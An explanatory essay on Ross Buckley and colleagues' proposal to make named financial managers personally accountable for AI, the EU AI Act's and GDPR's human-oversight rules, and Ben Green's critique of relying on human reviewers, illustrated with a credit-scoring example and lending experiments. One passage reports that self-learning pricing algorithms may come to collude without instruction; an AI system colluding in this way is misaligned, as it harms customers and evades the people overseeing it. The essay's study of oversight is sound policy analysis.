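# Ross Buckley on human accountability for AI in finance, and the critics of human oversight

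## What Buckley and his co-authors mean by putting the human in the loop

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence to score loan applicants, trade securities, look for money laundering and answer customers. Often nobody at the firm can explain exactly how a system reached a particular result, which makes an old question in financial regulation more pressing: who is accountable when something goes wrong? Ross Buckley and his co-authors, a group of financial lawyers, propose "putting the human in the loop". They mainly mean that a person should answer for the system as a whole, whether or not that person ever sees one of its decisions. Many other people use the phrase to mean that a person takes part in each automated decision.

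Ross Buckley, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, has written widely on financial technology, digital currencies and data sharing, as UNSW's *Select Publications* shows. He also holds a fellowship for work on adapting Australian law to the growth of data and its analysis by algorithms, according to the Australian Research Council's *2020 Laureate Profile*.

Buckley developed the proposal with Dirk Zetzsche of the University of Luxembourg and with Douglas Arner and Brian Tang, both of the University of Hong Kong. Its fullest version is their 2021 *Sydney Law Review* article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. They argue that financial regulators should make named senior managers personally answerable for the AI in their part of the firm, and should not accept the excuse that nobody could have understood it.

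### The black box problem and a refused loan

Buckley and his co-authors treat AI as a special case because of the black box problem. They define it as the risk that an AI system produces bad results that nobody recognised or anticipated, either because people struggle to understand its inner workings or because it runs without their supervision or involvement. In their introduction they add a legal worry, that these may be results for which arguably only the AI is responsible. The problem is partly that nobody knew about the results and partly that, as a result, nobody is legally to blame. Their proposal addresses the lack of legal blame directly, but it addresses the lack of knowledge only by giving somebody a strong reason to find out.

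Buckley and colleagues mention a credit model that scores people on how consistently they use their phones, and may therefore give lower scores to people who put their phones away one day a week for religious reasons. If a bank bought such a model from a vendor and the model rejected an observant applicant with a steady income, two quite different people at the bank could count as the human in the loop.

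The human in the loop can mean two different people. The first, the case reviewer, is a loan officer who looks at the refusal before it goes out and can confirm or reverse it. The second, the accountable manager, is the head of retail lending, who never sees the application but has to explain to the regulator why the bank uses a model that turns such applicants away, and who may face a personal penalty if the explanation is poor. The case reviewer has to judge whether this refusal is right, and in a single file a weekly gap in phone use may look like ordinary unreliability. The accountable manager has to know what data the model uses, how often it refuses different groups of customers, and what the bank will do when a fault turns up. A law can require either person without the other, and Buckley's main concern is the accountable manager.

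### From opaque systems to liable managers

The argument starts from three features of AI in finance. The first is information asymmetry. Vendors often understand an algorithm far better than the bank that buys it or the supervisor that inspects the bank, and for commercial reasons they tend not to explain it fully. The second is data dependency. A system's effects can change with the data it draws on, so a lending model that treated one pool of applicants fairly may discriminate in another. The third is interdependency, which arises when systems react to one another. Trading algorithms that all respond within milliseconds have already caused flash crashes, which are sudden bouts of extreme volatility.

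The authors conclude from this that external governance, meaning a regulator's supervision of a firm, will not control AI well. Licensing, the obvious candidate, would require a supervisor to approve the loan model before the bank uses it. But approval takes time and money, and programmers make small changes to such models often, sometimes daily, so the bank would have to seek fresh approval constantly or give up on small improvements. Testing before approval has limited value if the test data differ from the data on later applicants. A model that keeps learning in use also soon differs from the one the supervisor approved, and the authors write that for such systems "authorisations will always be outdated".

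That last point applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. If a bank freezes its credit model between releases, the supervisor's approval is still slow and expensive, but it is not automatically out of date.

A regulator who wants to penalise a bank or its staff after the event usually has to prove negligence or ill intent, which is hard if the regulator cannot establish what the system did or where its limits lay. Penalising the system itself would be pointless, since a loan model has no salary or career to lose. The authors also consider giving an algorithm limited legal personality and its own capital, with a kill switch that stops it once claims have used up the capital. They object that nobody can set the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are vague.

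This leaves internal governance, meaning the firm's own controls, and the problem of getting the firm to take them seriously. If the regulator can penalise a manager for failures in a given area, that manager has good reason to learn what the AI there does, press the vendor for answers, and reject a system that nobody can explain. Buckley and his co-authors therefore conclude that the law should assign that responsibility in advance, "eliminating the black box argument as a defence". They argue this from incentives and offer no data on how managers have behaved under such rules.

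Supervisors have a large role in the scheme, larger than they had at first. In a 2020 draft, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues wrote of reducing external supervision. By 2021 the same four authors wanted supervisors to work mainly by setting the standard a firm's internal governance must meet.

Buckley and his colleagues illustrate what they fear with a failure of ordinary software. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia confirmed a penalty of A$1.3 billion against the bank Westpac, then the largest civil penalty in the country's history. Programming errors in Westpac's own remittance software, together with wider failures of risk management, had led to 23 million breaches of financial crime laws over five years. The bank did not report transfers that it should have reported, including customers' payments for child exploitation abroad. A case reviewer would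 have been little help, because the software never produced the missing reports. Buckley and his colleagues do not describe the program as AI, and they call it relatively innocuous looking. The case still supports their argument, because a fault in a model that nobody at the bank understands could be even harder to catch than one in the bank's own conventional program. They also cite Deutsche Bank, where two wrongly defined settings in the systems for detecting financial crime went undiscovered from 2010 until 2019.

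### How a personal responsibility regime works

Buckley and his co-authors want to extend to AI the existing rules that hold financial managers accountable. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries began to assign duties to named managers and to penalise or disqualify those who failed to carry them out.

Australia's version, when they wrote, was the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which took effect for large banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. Under it, a bank had to give the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority an accountability statement listing each senior person's responsibilities, and an accountability map showing how responsibilities were divided across the whole bank. These people had to act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence, and to deal openly with the regulator. They also had to take reasonable steps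 to prevent anything that would harm the bank's prudential standing, which is roughly how sound the regulator considers it. A wider scheme replaced this one for banks in March 2024 and reached insurers and pension trustees in March 2025, as the law firm MinterEllison's *Financial Accountability Regime* explains. When Buckley and his co-authors wrote, the wider scheme was still a proposal, which at that stage included civil penalties for individuals in breach.

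The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks and similar firms in 2016, and the authorities extended it to insurers in 2018 and to asset managers at the end of 2019. Each senior manager needs regulators' approval and has a statement of responsibilities. Firms themselves certify that less senior employees whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them, and most staff are bound by conduct rules. A senior manager may delegate, but must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and make sure that person does the job. The sanction managers have most reason to fear is disqualification, which Buckley and his co-authors compare to a death penalty in corporate life.

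The regulator therefore already holds a document naming the head of retail lending as responsible for consumer credit. When complaints about the phone-based model come in, that person cannot avoid responsibility by saying the vendor built it. In *Regulating AI in Finance*, a short summary on an Oxford law blog, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) explain that managers answer for themselves, their staff, their outside contractors and their IT, including AI. The authors want regulators to write AI into these duties explicitly. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of securities regulators, took a similar position in its June 2020 consultation. Its first suggestion was that firms designate senior managers to oversee the development, testing, use and monitoring of AI.

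Buckley and his co-authors are ambiguous about whether a manager who did everything right would still be liable. They write that the individual and the board will remain responsible for any harm if a culture of diligence fails to develop, but also that due diligence and explainability will be key to a personal defence. These statements are consistent if the head of lending could not plead that nobody can know why the model refused these people, but could defend themselves by showing what they did to find out and what they changed. On that reading, the regime punishes carelessness about opaque systems, and a harm that occurred despite a manager's care might go unpunished.

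### Due diligence, explainability and review committees

Since so much hangs on what a careful manager does, the authors propose three tools to give the idea some content.

AI due diligence takes place before the bank buys a system or switches it on. The bank takes full stock of the system's characteristics, which includes mapping the data sets it uses and their biases, gaps and quality. In the loan case, this step is the most likely to catch the problem, because somebody would have to write down that the model relies on telephone use and then ask whom that puts at a disadvantage.

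Explainability means that someone must be able to explain the system's functions, limits and risks for as long as it is in use. The standard depends on the audience. A senior manager needs to understand enough to take responsibility for the model, a regulator or court needs enough to judge the manager, and an applicant who is refused wants to know why. Buckley and colleagues want regulators to begin with the managers, require documentation, set the level of detail by risk and audience, and then check that firms comply. In the 2020 draft, Zetzsche and colleagues asked for far more detail, enough to allow "remanufacturing of the code". A bank that bought its model from a vendor that keeps its workings secret could hardly have met that standard.

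Buckley and his co-authors call the looser standard non-waivable, and describe explainability as a necessary minimum for having a human in the loop. But when discussing sanctions, they suggest that regulators might decide according to risk whether to require explainability at all. A lender with an accurate model that can't be explained would want to know whether explainability is always required or depends on the risk.

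AI review committees are panels of independent experts from several disciplines. Buckley and his co-authors borrow the idea from firms outside finance. Axon, which makes body cameras for police, accepted its ethics board's recommendation to hold off on facial recognition in those cameras. Other committees have achieved less, and the co-authors cite a report that Google disbanded one of its committees after disagreements. These committees only advise. Responsibility stays with the managers and the board, so the head of lending would still be accountable for a loan model that the committee had approved.

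### The difficulties the authors raise themselves

Buckley and his co-authors argue that firms already have ways to control AI from inside, such as internal reporting, risk limits, budgets for code and data, and pay schemes that do not reward recklessness, and that a personally liable manager will have strong reasons to improve them. This is their reply to an objection they put first, that if a specialised supervisor cannot control AI from outside, a senior manager who neither writes code nor handles data may do no better from inside. They would also hold responsible the people who develop, buy and deploy AI. They want an off switch for any self-learning system that goes wrong and a plan for carrying on without it. The draft required an off switch for all AI in finance, and required banks to be able to work with the AI turned off, for instance by allocating loans by hand. The authors have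 softened this position too, and the published article makes the switch depend on an assessment of risk and impact.

Most of that reply explains why a manager would want to control the system, but the objection was about whether the manager can. The off switch is the better answer, because a head of lending who doesn't understand the mathematics can still decline to use a model that nobody will explain. They can also stop a model whose loan refusals look wrong, provided someone notices the problem.

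Near the end of the article, Buckley and his co-authors say they have seen senior finance professionals, including some at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they would not accept from other suppliers, apparently because technology makes them nervous. They call for a change of culture and recommend a checklist by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which has buyers ask, among other things, whether something simpler would do just as well and whether the system helps in practice. But large Australian banks had been under the accountability regime since July 2018. If managers there accepted such assurances after that date, personal liability had not yet made them as demanding as the argument requires.

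Greed is another problem. Before the 2008 crisis, senior managers struggled to understand the risks of complex structured products and had little incentive to stop selling them, because the profits raised their own pay and standing. A lucrative AI system could tempt managers in the same way. Buckley and his co-authors concede that their proposal doesn't remove the profit motive. It counters that motive with personal consequences for managers, and a review committee adds someone else who can ask awkward questions.

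They treat collusion between AI systems as a version of the same temptation. Self-learning pricing algorithms may come to cooperate because it is more profitable than competing, without anybody having told them to collude. The World Economic Forum has suggested restricting what such systems can communicate, requiring a valid business reason for their decisions, and having people oversee those decisions. Buckley and his co-authors like these ideas but doubt that they will always suffice, and fall back on documentation, liability and the threat of disqualification. This reply seems to me to work best on a manager who knows about the collusion and tolerates it. If the loan models of two banks drifted towards the same high interest rates, each head of lending could have complete records and an honest explanation for their own model and still miss the pattern, because it appears only when the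 banks are compared. A competition authority looking at both banks from outside would have a better chance of seeing it.

The last worry is that the regime may deter good managers from working with AI if doing so can end their careers. That would slow useful innovation and leave the jobs to less thoughtful people. In response, the authors propose continuing education and rewards for good conduct alongside the penalties. Start-up founders know software but have seldom run a regulated firm, so the authors would let a start-up's board and executives meet the experience requirements as a group. Anyone with a specific personal responsibility would still need expertise in that area.

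Westpac set off a debate about how to allocate blame. Managers who each answer for only one area may stop watching their colleagues, while managers who all answer for everything may watch one another closely and become too timid to try anything new. The authors suggest a compromise in which managers share some core duties and carry others alone.

### Where the two senses run together

Later versions keep the thesis. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance and other Regulated Industries* (Arner, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), a chapter that adds Lucien van Romburg as an author, presents human responsibility as an answer for any regulated industry. The 2021 article had already made this claim in its conclusion. Another chapter, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche, 2023), defines the black box problem in almost the same words as before.

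Buckley and his co-authors have never written only about the accountable manager. They open the 2021 article with the need to involve people in "using, monitoring and supervising AI", which sounds more like work for a case reviewer or a technical team than for a head of lending. They approve of the World Economic Forum's proposal that people oversee AI decisions to guard against collusion. Their discussion of ethics combines both senses of "human in the loop" in one sentence, which says that AI needs human monitoring and guidance because some person or group must be responsible for what it does. They also repeat the Forum's warning that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to challenge it. The scholar Ben Green has a similar concern. He argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms and that laws should not make such oversight their main safeguard.

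Holding managers accountable and having people supervise the AI are hard to keep separate. Buckley and his co-authors define part of the black box problem as AI that runs outside human supervision, and a manager who never looks at a single decision does not solve that. Somebody at the bank still has to monitor the loan model, which the EU's AI Act makes a legal duty for high-risk systems. A head of lending who wants to show that they took reasonable steps will very probably begin by appointing someone to review cases.

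## What EU law requires of the people who oversee AI

If the bank in the loan example operated in the EU, two laws would govern how its staff work with the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and its rules for consumer credit models start in December 2027. The core of Buckley's proposal is to make a named senior manager personally answerable for the system, and neither law's provision on human involvement does this. However, the AI Act lets banks meet one of its duties by following the governance rules in financial law.

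### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

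Suppose the bank's website refuses the observant applicant within seconds and no employee sees the file. Article 22 of the GDPR clearly covers this, since the recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank might try to avoid the article by having a loan officer sign each refusal. A person would then have taken part in every decision, even if the officer never disagreed with the score.

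The Court of Justice of the European Union made that kind of avoidance harder in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

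The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The judges also saw that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score and the bank generally wouldn't know it. This is the information asymmetry between vendor and bank that Buckley and his co-authors describe. Because this kind of scoring counts as an automated decision, it is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German law supplied one.

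The ruling fits almost exactly if the vendor of the phone-based model runs it and sends the bank a score for each applicant. It fits less closely if the bank runs the model itself and a loan officer signs the refusals, because the Court stressed that its case involved three parties. But the judges looked at how far the score determined the outcome, so Article 22 probably still applies to the bank if the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

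### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act first addresses the provider, which is the vendor in the loan example. A bank that develops a model for its own use is both provider and deployer. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the vendor might build a screen that shows what lowered a score and instruct the bank to compare refusal rates across groups of customers every month.

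Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. At the bank, they would need to know that the score rewards regular phone use. They would probably also need figures on refusals in bulk.
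- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The wording covers awareness of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. A loan officer can be fully aware of it and still defer to the score.
- **Interpret the output.** A credit score rests on how other people with similar characteristics have behaved. A low one tells the officer something about people with similar phone records, and much less about whether this applicant, who has a steady income, will repay.
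- **Override.** In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to leave the system unused, or disregard or reverse its output. Here, that means granting the loan.
- **Stop.** Overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. For a lending model, a safe state presumably means that waiting applications go to staff instead of being refused by default. Buckley and his co-authors' off switch does the same job.

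Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use these abilities on a given loan application. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 contains no such rule for loans. Under the AI Act, a bank could let the model refuse thousands of applicants automatically, as long as suitable people could monitor it and step in. Article 22 of the GDPR would still limit what the bank could do.

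### What the bank must do, and what it may leave to financial law

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior officer who needs a superior's permission to depart from a score arguably lacks authority, and one who has only a minute to review each file arguably lacks support.

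The bank must also follow the vendor's instructions and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty is directly relevant when the system uses phone records and treats a weekly day of rest as a sign of unreliability.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But for financial institutions already subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law, the monitoring obligation is "deemed to be fulfilled by complying with the rules on internal governance". A bank can therefore monitor its loan model through the controls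 it already runs, and financial law determines whether those controls are good enough. A similar rule lets it keep the system's logs with its other financial records.

The special rule gives Buckley's preferred method, internal governance, a real but narrow place in the Act, because it mentions only monitoring. The bank must still appoint competent overseers with authority, and the vendor must still build a system that they can oversee. The duties to suspend a risky system and report it are in the same subparagraph as the duty to monitor, so a bank might argue that financial law replaces those too. The narrower reading seems better, because the exemption refers only to "the monitoring obligation".

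Article 26(5) also does not require anyone to be personally liable. A bank benefits from it by following EU governance rules, whether or not those rules expose the head of lending to a penalty. The Australian and British regimes that Buckley and his co-authors take as models are not EU law, so following them would not count. Where a country has a personal responsibility regime, Article 26 leaves it in place, and the head of lending would also have to answer for whether the bank chose overseers who could do the job.

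### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, as the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch explains. For financial products, it covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. According to the recital on credit scoring, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, credit-scoring systems are included because they affect access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

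The phone-based model falls within the list. The Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but under the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), systems that profile people do not qualify. The Court in SCHUFA treated credit scoring as profiling, so the vendor probably could not use the exemption. A model that scores only companies would fall outside this entry, which concerns natural persons.

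A system whose main purpose is detecting fraud is not high-risk. Anti-money-laundering systems are normally not high-risk either, unless the provider also intends them for assessing credit, as the law firm William Fry explains in *High risk AI in financial services*. Trading is not on the list of high-risk uses.

These exclusions cover much of what worried Buckley and his co-authors, from trading algorithms to the kinds of financial-crime system that failed at Westpac and Deutsche Bank. Articles 14 and 26 would not normally apply to an AI system doing any of those jobs, but the system would still fall within some manager's area of responsibility. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to listed uses, so it could still apply if, for example, a fraud alert automatically closed somebody's account.

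### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26.

Systems already on the market are exempt for much longer. If the vendor first sells the phone-based model before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 would also benefit. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How long the exemption lasts therefore largely depends on what counts as a significant change. Programmers alter such models often, so a vendor will have good reason to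 describe each alteration as minor. Personal responsibility regimes don't have this gap, because a manager is responsible for both old and new systems.

The lawmakers' reasons for the delay included late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In July 2026 they also told the Commission to issue guidelines on a group of articles that includes Articles 14 and 26, but they set no deadline for those guidelines. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* based on the June 2024 version of the Act. But without harmonised standards, a vendor has no agreed technical test for whether people can "effectively" oversee a loan model.

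### How the Act's duty differs from Buckley's

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Personal responsibility regime extended to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | The provider, for design; the deployer, for appointing overseers and using the system properly | A named senior manager, with the board |
| When it applies | To high-risk systems, from design through use | To all AI in the manager's area, from before purchase through use |
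| What counts as compliance | Capable people can understand, override and stop the system | The manager took reasonable steps and can explain them |
| Who faces the penalty | The provider or deployer, normally a company | The manager, who may lose the right to work in the role |

The penalties differ because the amended Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers. A loan officer who fails to notice the pattern of refusals is not an operator merely because the bank assigned them to oversee the model, and neither is the head of lending.

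Either set of rules can catch a failure that the other misses. If the bank appoints trained overseers who have a working override but never use it, the bank may well have complied with Article 26(2). A financial regulator could still ask the head of lending why nobody acted on months of odd refusals. If the vendor sells a model that nobody can properly monitor, the AI Act applies to the vendor directly. The existing personal responsibility regimes affect the vendor only through the bank's manager, who can refuse to buy the model but cannot redesign it.

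### Monitoring compared with a signature

The two EU provisions also call for different kinds of human involvement. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish these kinds by whether the system could reach a decision without the person. If it could not, as when a loan officer must sign every refusal, they call the person a human in the loop, which corresponds to the case reviewer. If the system would decide anyway and the person can prevent or change the result, the person is a human on the loop. They place human oversight under Article 14 in this second group, with the added requirement that the overseer is prepared and able to intervene.

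From this they argue that well-designed monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better than the human participation that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. Requiring someone to sign off on a decision doesn't ensure that they review it properly. In the loan case, a person who studied a month of refusals would be far more likely to notice how the phone data affect observant customers than an officer who approved the refusals one at a time.

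The argument is persuasive about patterns but weaker about individuals. A monthly review helps next month's applicants, but it does nothing for the person the bank has already refused unless someone reopens the file. Article 22's right to human intervention is meant for that person, at least where the bank relies on a contract or consent. Baum and Laux also read Article 22 in its most formal sense, but after SCHUFA, a signature that merely follows the score may not satisfy even the GDPR.

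They recognise that the same officer may have to sign refusals and oversee the model, and that people who run a process find it harder to judge it critically. They suggest spreading oversight across several levels, so that someone not involved in the individual decisions reviews the overall pattern. A bank could give that work to a separate team reporting to the accountable manager. All of this assumes that overseers with training and authority can recognise when the system is wrong, but Ben Green argues that they cannot do so reliably.

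## Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws that require a person to review an algorithm's output before it affects someone depend on the reviewer to notice when the algorithm is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared that expectation with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot meet it. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment about a particular output when the algorithm gives it, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial.

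Green, then at the University of Michigan, was writing about government bodies such as courts, police forces and welfare agencies. But some of the policies he studied also cover private organisations, and he says much of his analysis applies to them too. A loan officer looking at a credit score is in much the same position as the judge.

### What 41 policies ask of the reviewer

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the role they give the human.

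Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that people already make the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of algorithms, so these rules don't cover many of the systems that anger the public. Where the rules do apply, an organisation can get round them by adding someone who approves everything. The SCHUFA ruling, a year later, made that harder for credit scores in the EU. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review, but the request has to come from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

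Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Green objects that people use this discretion badly. One reason is automation bias, or over-reliance on the system. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often err in the other direction by overruling recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

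The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the word, but they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. Green replies that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, and that this has not made decisions better. Explanations can lead people to trust an output more even when it is wrong. People who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight against other considerations, without realising it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

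Green also cites some evidence against his case. A study of the child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

### How blame moves to front-line staff

Green argues that human oversight policies are flawed because people are unable to oversee algorithms, and because the policies make bad systems look acceptable and protect the people who chose those systems.

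Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. In his view, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges.

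The shift of blame is easiest to see in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had decided that the police would use the system. He would not excuse front-line staff completely, but he would blame them less if their leaders had given them a task that nobody had shown people could do. At the bank, the equivalent would be a loan officer taking the blame for a loan refused by a model that someone more senior had bought.

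### How overrides can add errors

Reviewers can be fairly good at spotting mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a model decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 500 wrong (the figures are invented for illustration). Reviewers override 600 decisions. They correct 200 of the model's errors but reverse 400 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 500 to 700.

These reviewers caught 40% of the model's errors and reversed only about 4% of its correct decisions, which is much better than chance. If they had reversed the decisions in 600 files chosen at random, they would have corrected about 30 errors and created 570, leaving 1,040 errors in total. But the model's correct decisions outnumbered its errors by 19 to one, so reversing even about 4% of them created more errors than the reviewers corrected.

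If reviewers make *n* overrides of yes-or-no decisions and a share *p* of them are right, the number of errors changes by *n*(1 − 2*p*), so errors fall only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, *p* is one third, which gives 200 extra errors.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but a bank might not. Suppose every override turns a refusal into an approval, and the bank considers refusing a sound borrower three times as bad as lending to someone who defaults. Overrides would then be worthwhile if more than a quarter of them were right, and the reviewers in the example would do some good.

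It also follows that reviewing gets harder as models improve, since there are fewer errors to find among more correct decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it was not.

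### Experiments on lending

Green had already run a loan experiment with Yiling Chen, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). In March 2019, they asked 732 online workers to each estimate the chance of default on 40 real loans. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with 1 being perfect.

People working without the model averaged 0.757, and the model alone scored 0.823. People who saw the model's prediction scored 0.802, so it helped them, but they would have done better by copying it. Having people guess before they saw the prediction raised the score significantly, to 0.813, but explaining the prediction did not. Telling people after each guess whether the borrower had defaulted lowered the score to 0.779, apparently because many of them then guessed close to 0% or 100%. Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's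 in any of these versions.

The participants were laypeople, so the experiment is weak evidence about loan officers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested professionals and published a report on the experiment in 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues write in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023, and had each choose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid in an earlier lending game.

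Some participants worked without AI. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally despite the warning. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they showed no such tendency, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women.

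But these professionals did not readily defer to the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The experiment supports Green's conclusion but complicates his explanation, because people who resisted the AI's advice still absorbed some of its discrimination. So the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias addresses only part of the problem.

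Pay can also discourage reviewers from reading an AI's explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

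### Where reviewers have helped

Reviewers have done better in some real lending firms. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluation, human reviewers working with an accurate algorithm outperformed either alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections. When reviewers could see the factors behind a recommendation, they didn't disagree much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree with, mainly those where the factors seemed to contradict one another. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as one would expect from the override rule.

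In another field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that reviewers made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. At a European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality, and that customers were more likely to follow it.

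The most detailed figures come from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms, and a loan officer interviews the applicant for about half an hour before deciding. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. Yet the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. Officers added more value when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, and at the busiest times of day.

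Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, and they had no data on applications that the company rejected. Profit is also a poor guide to fairness. Still, the study suggests that some reviewers succeed because they can find information the model doesn't have. For instance, a loan officer who calls the applicant could learn in a minute that a religious day of rest explains the gaps in the phone records.

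### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, give reviewers much more to check than a score. If an agent collected an applicant's documents, worked out their income and drafted the refusal, the loan officer would have to check each of those steps as well as the result.

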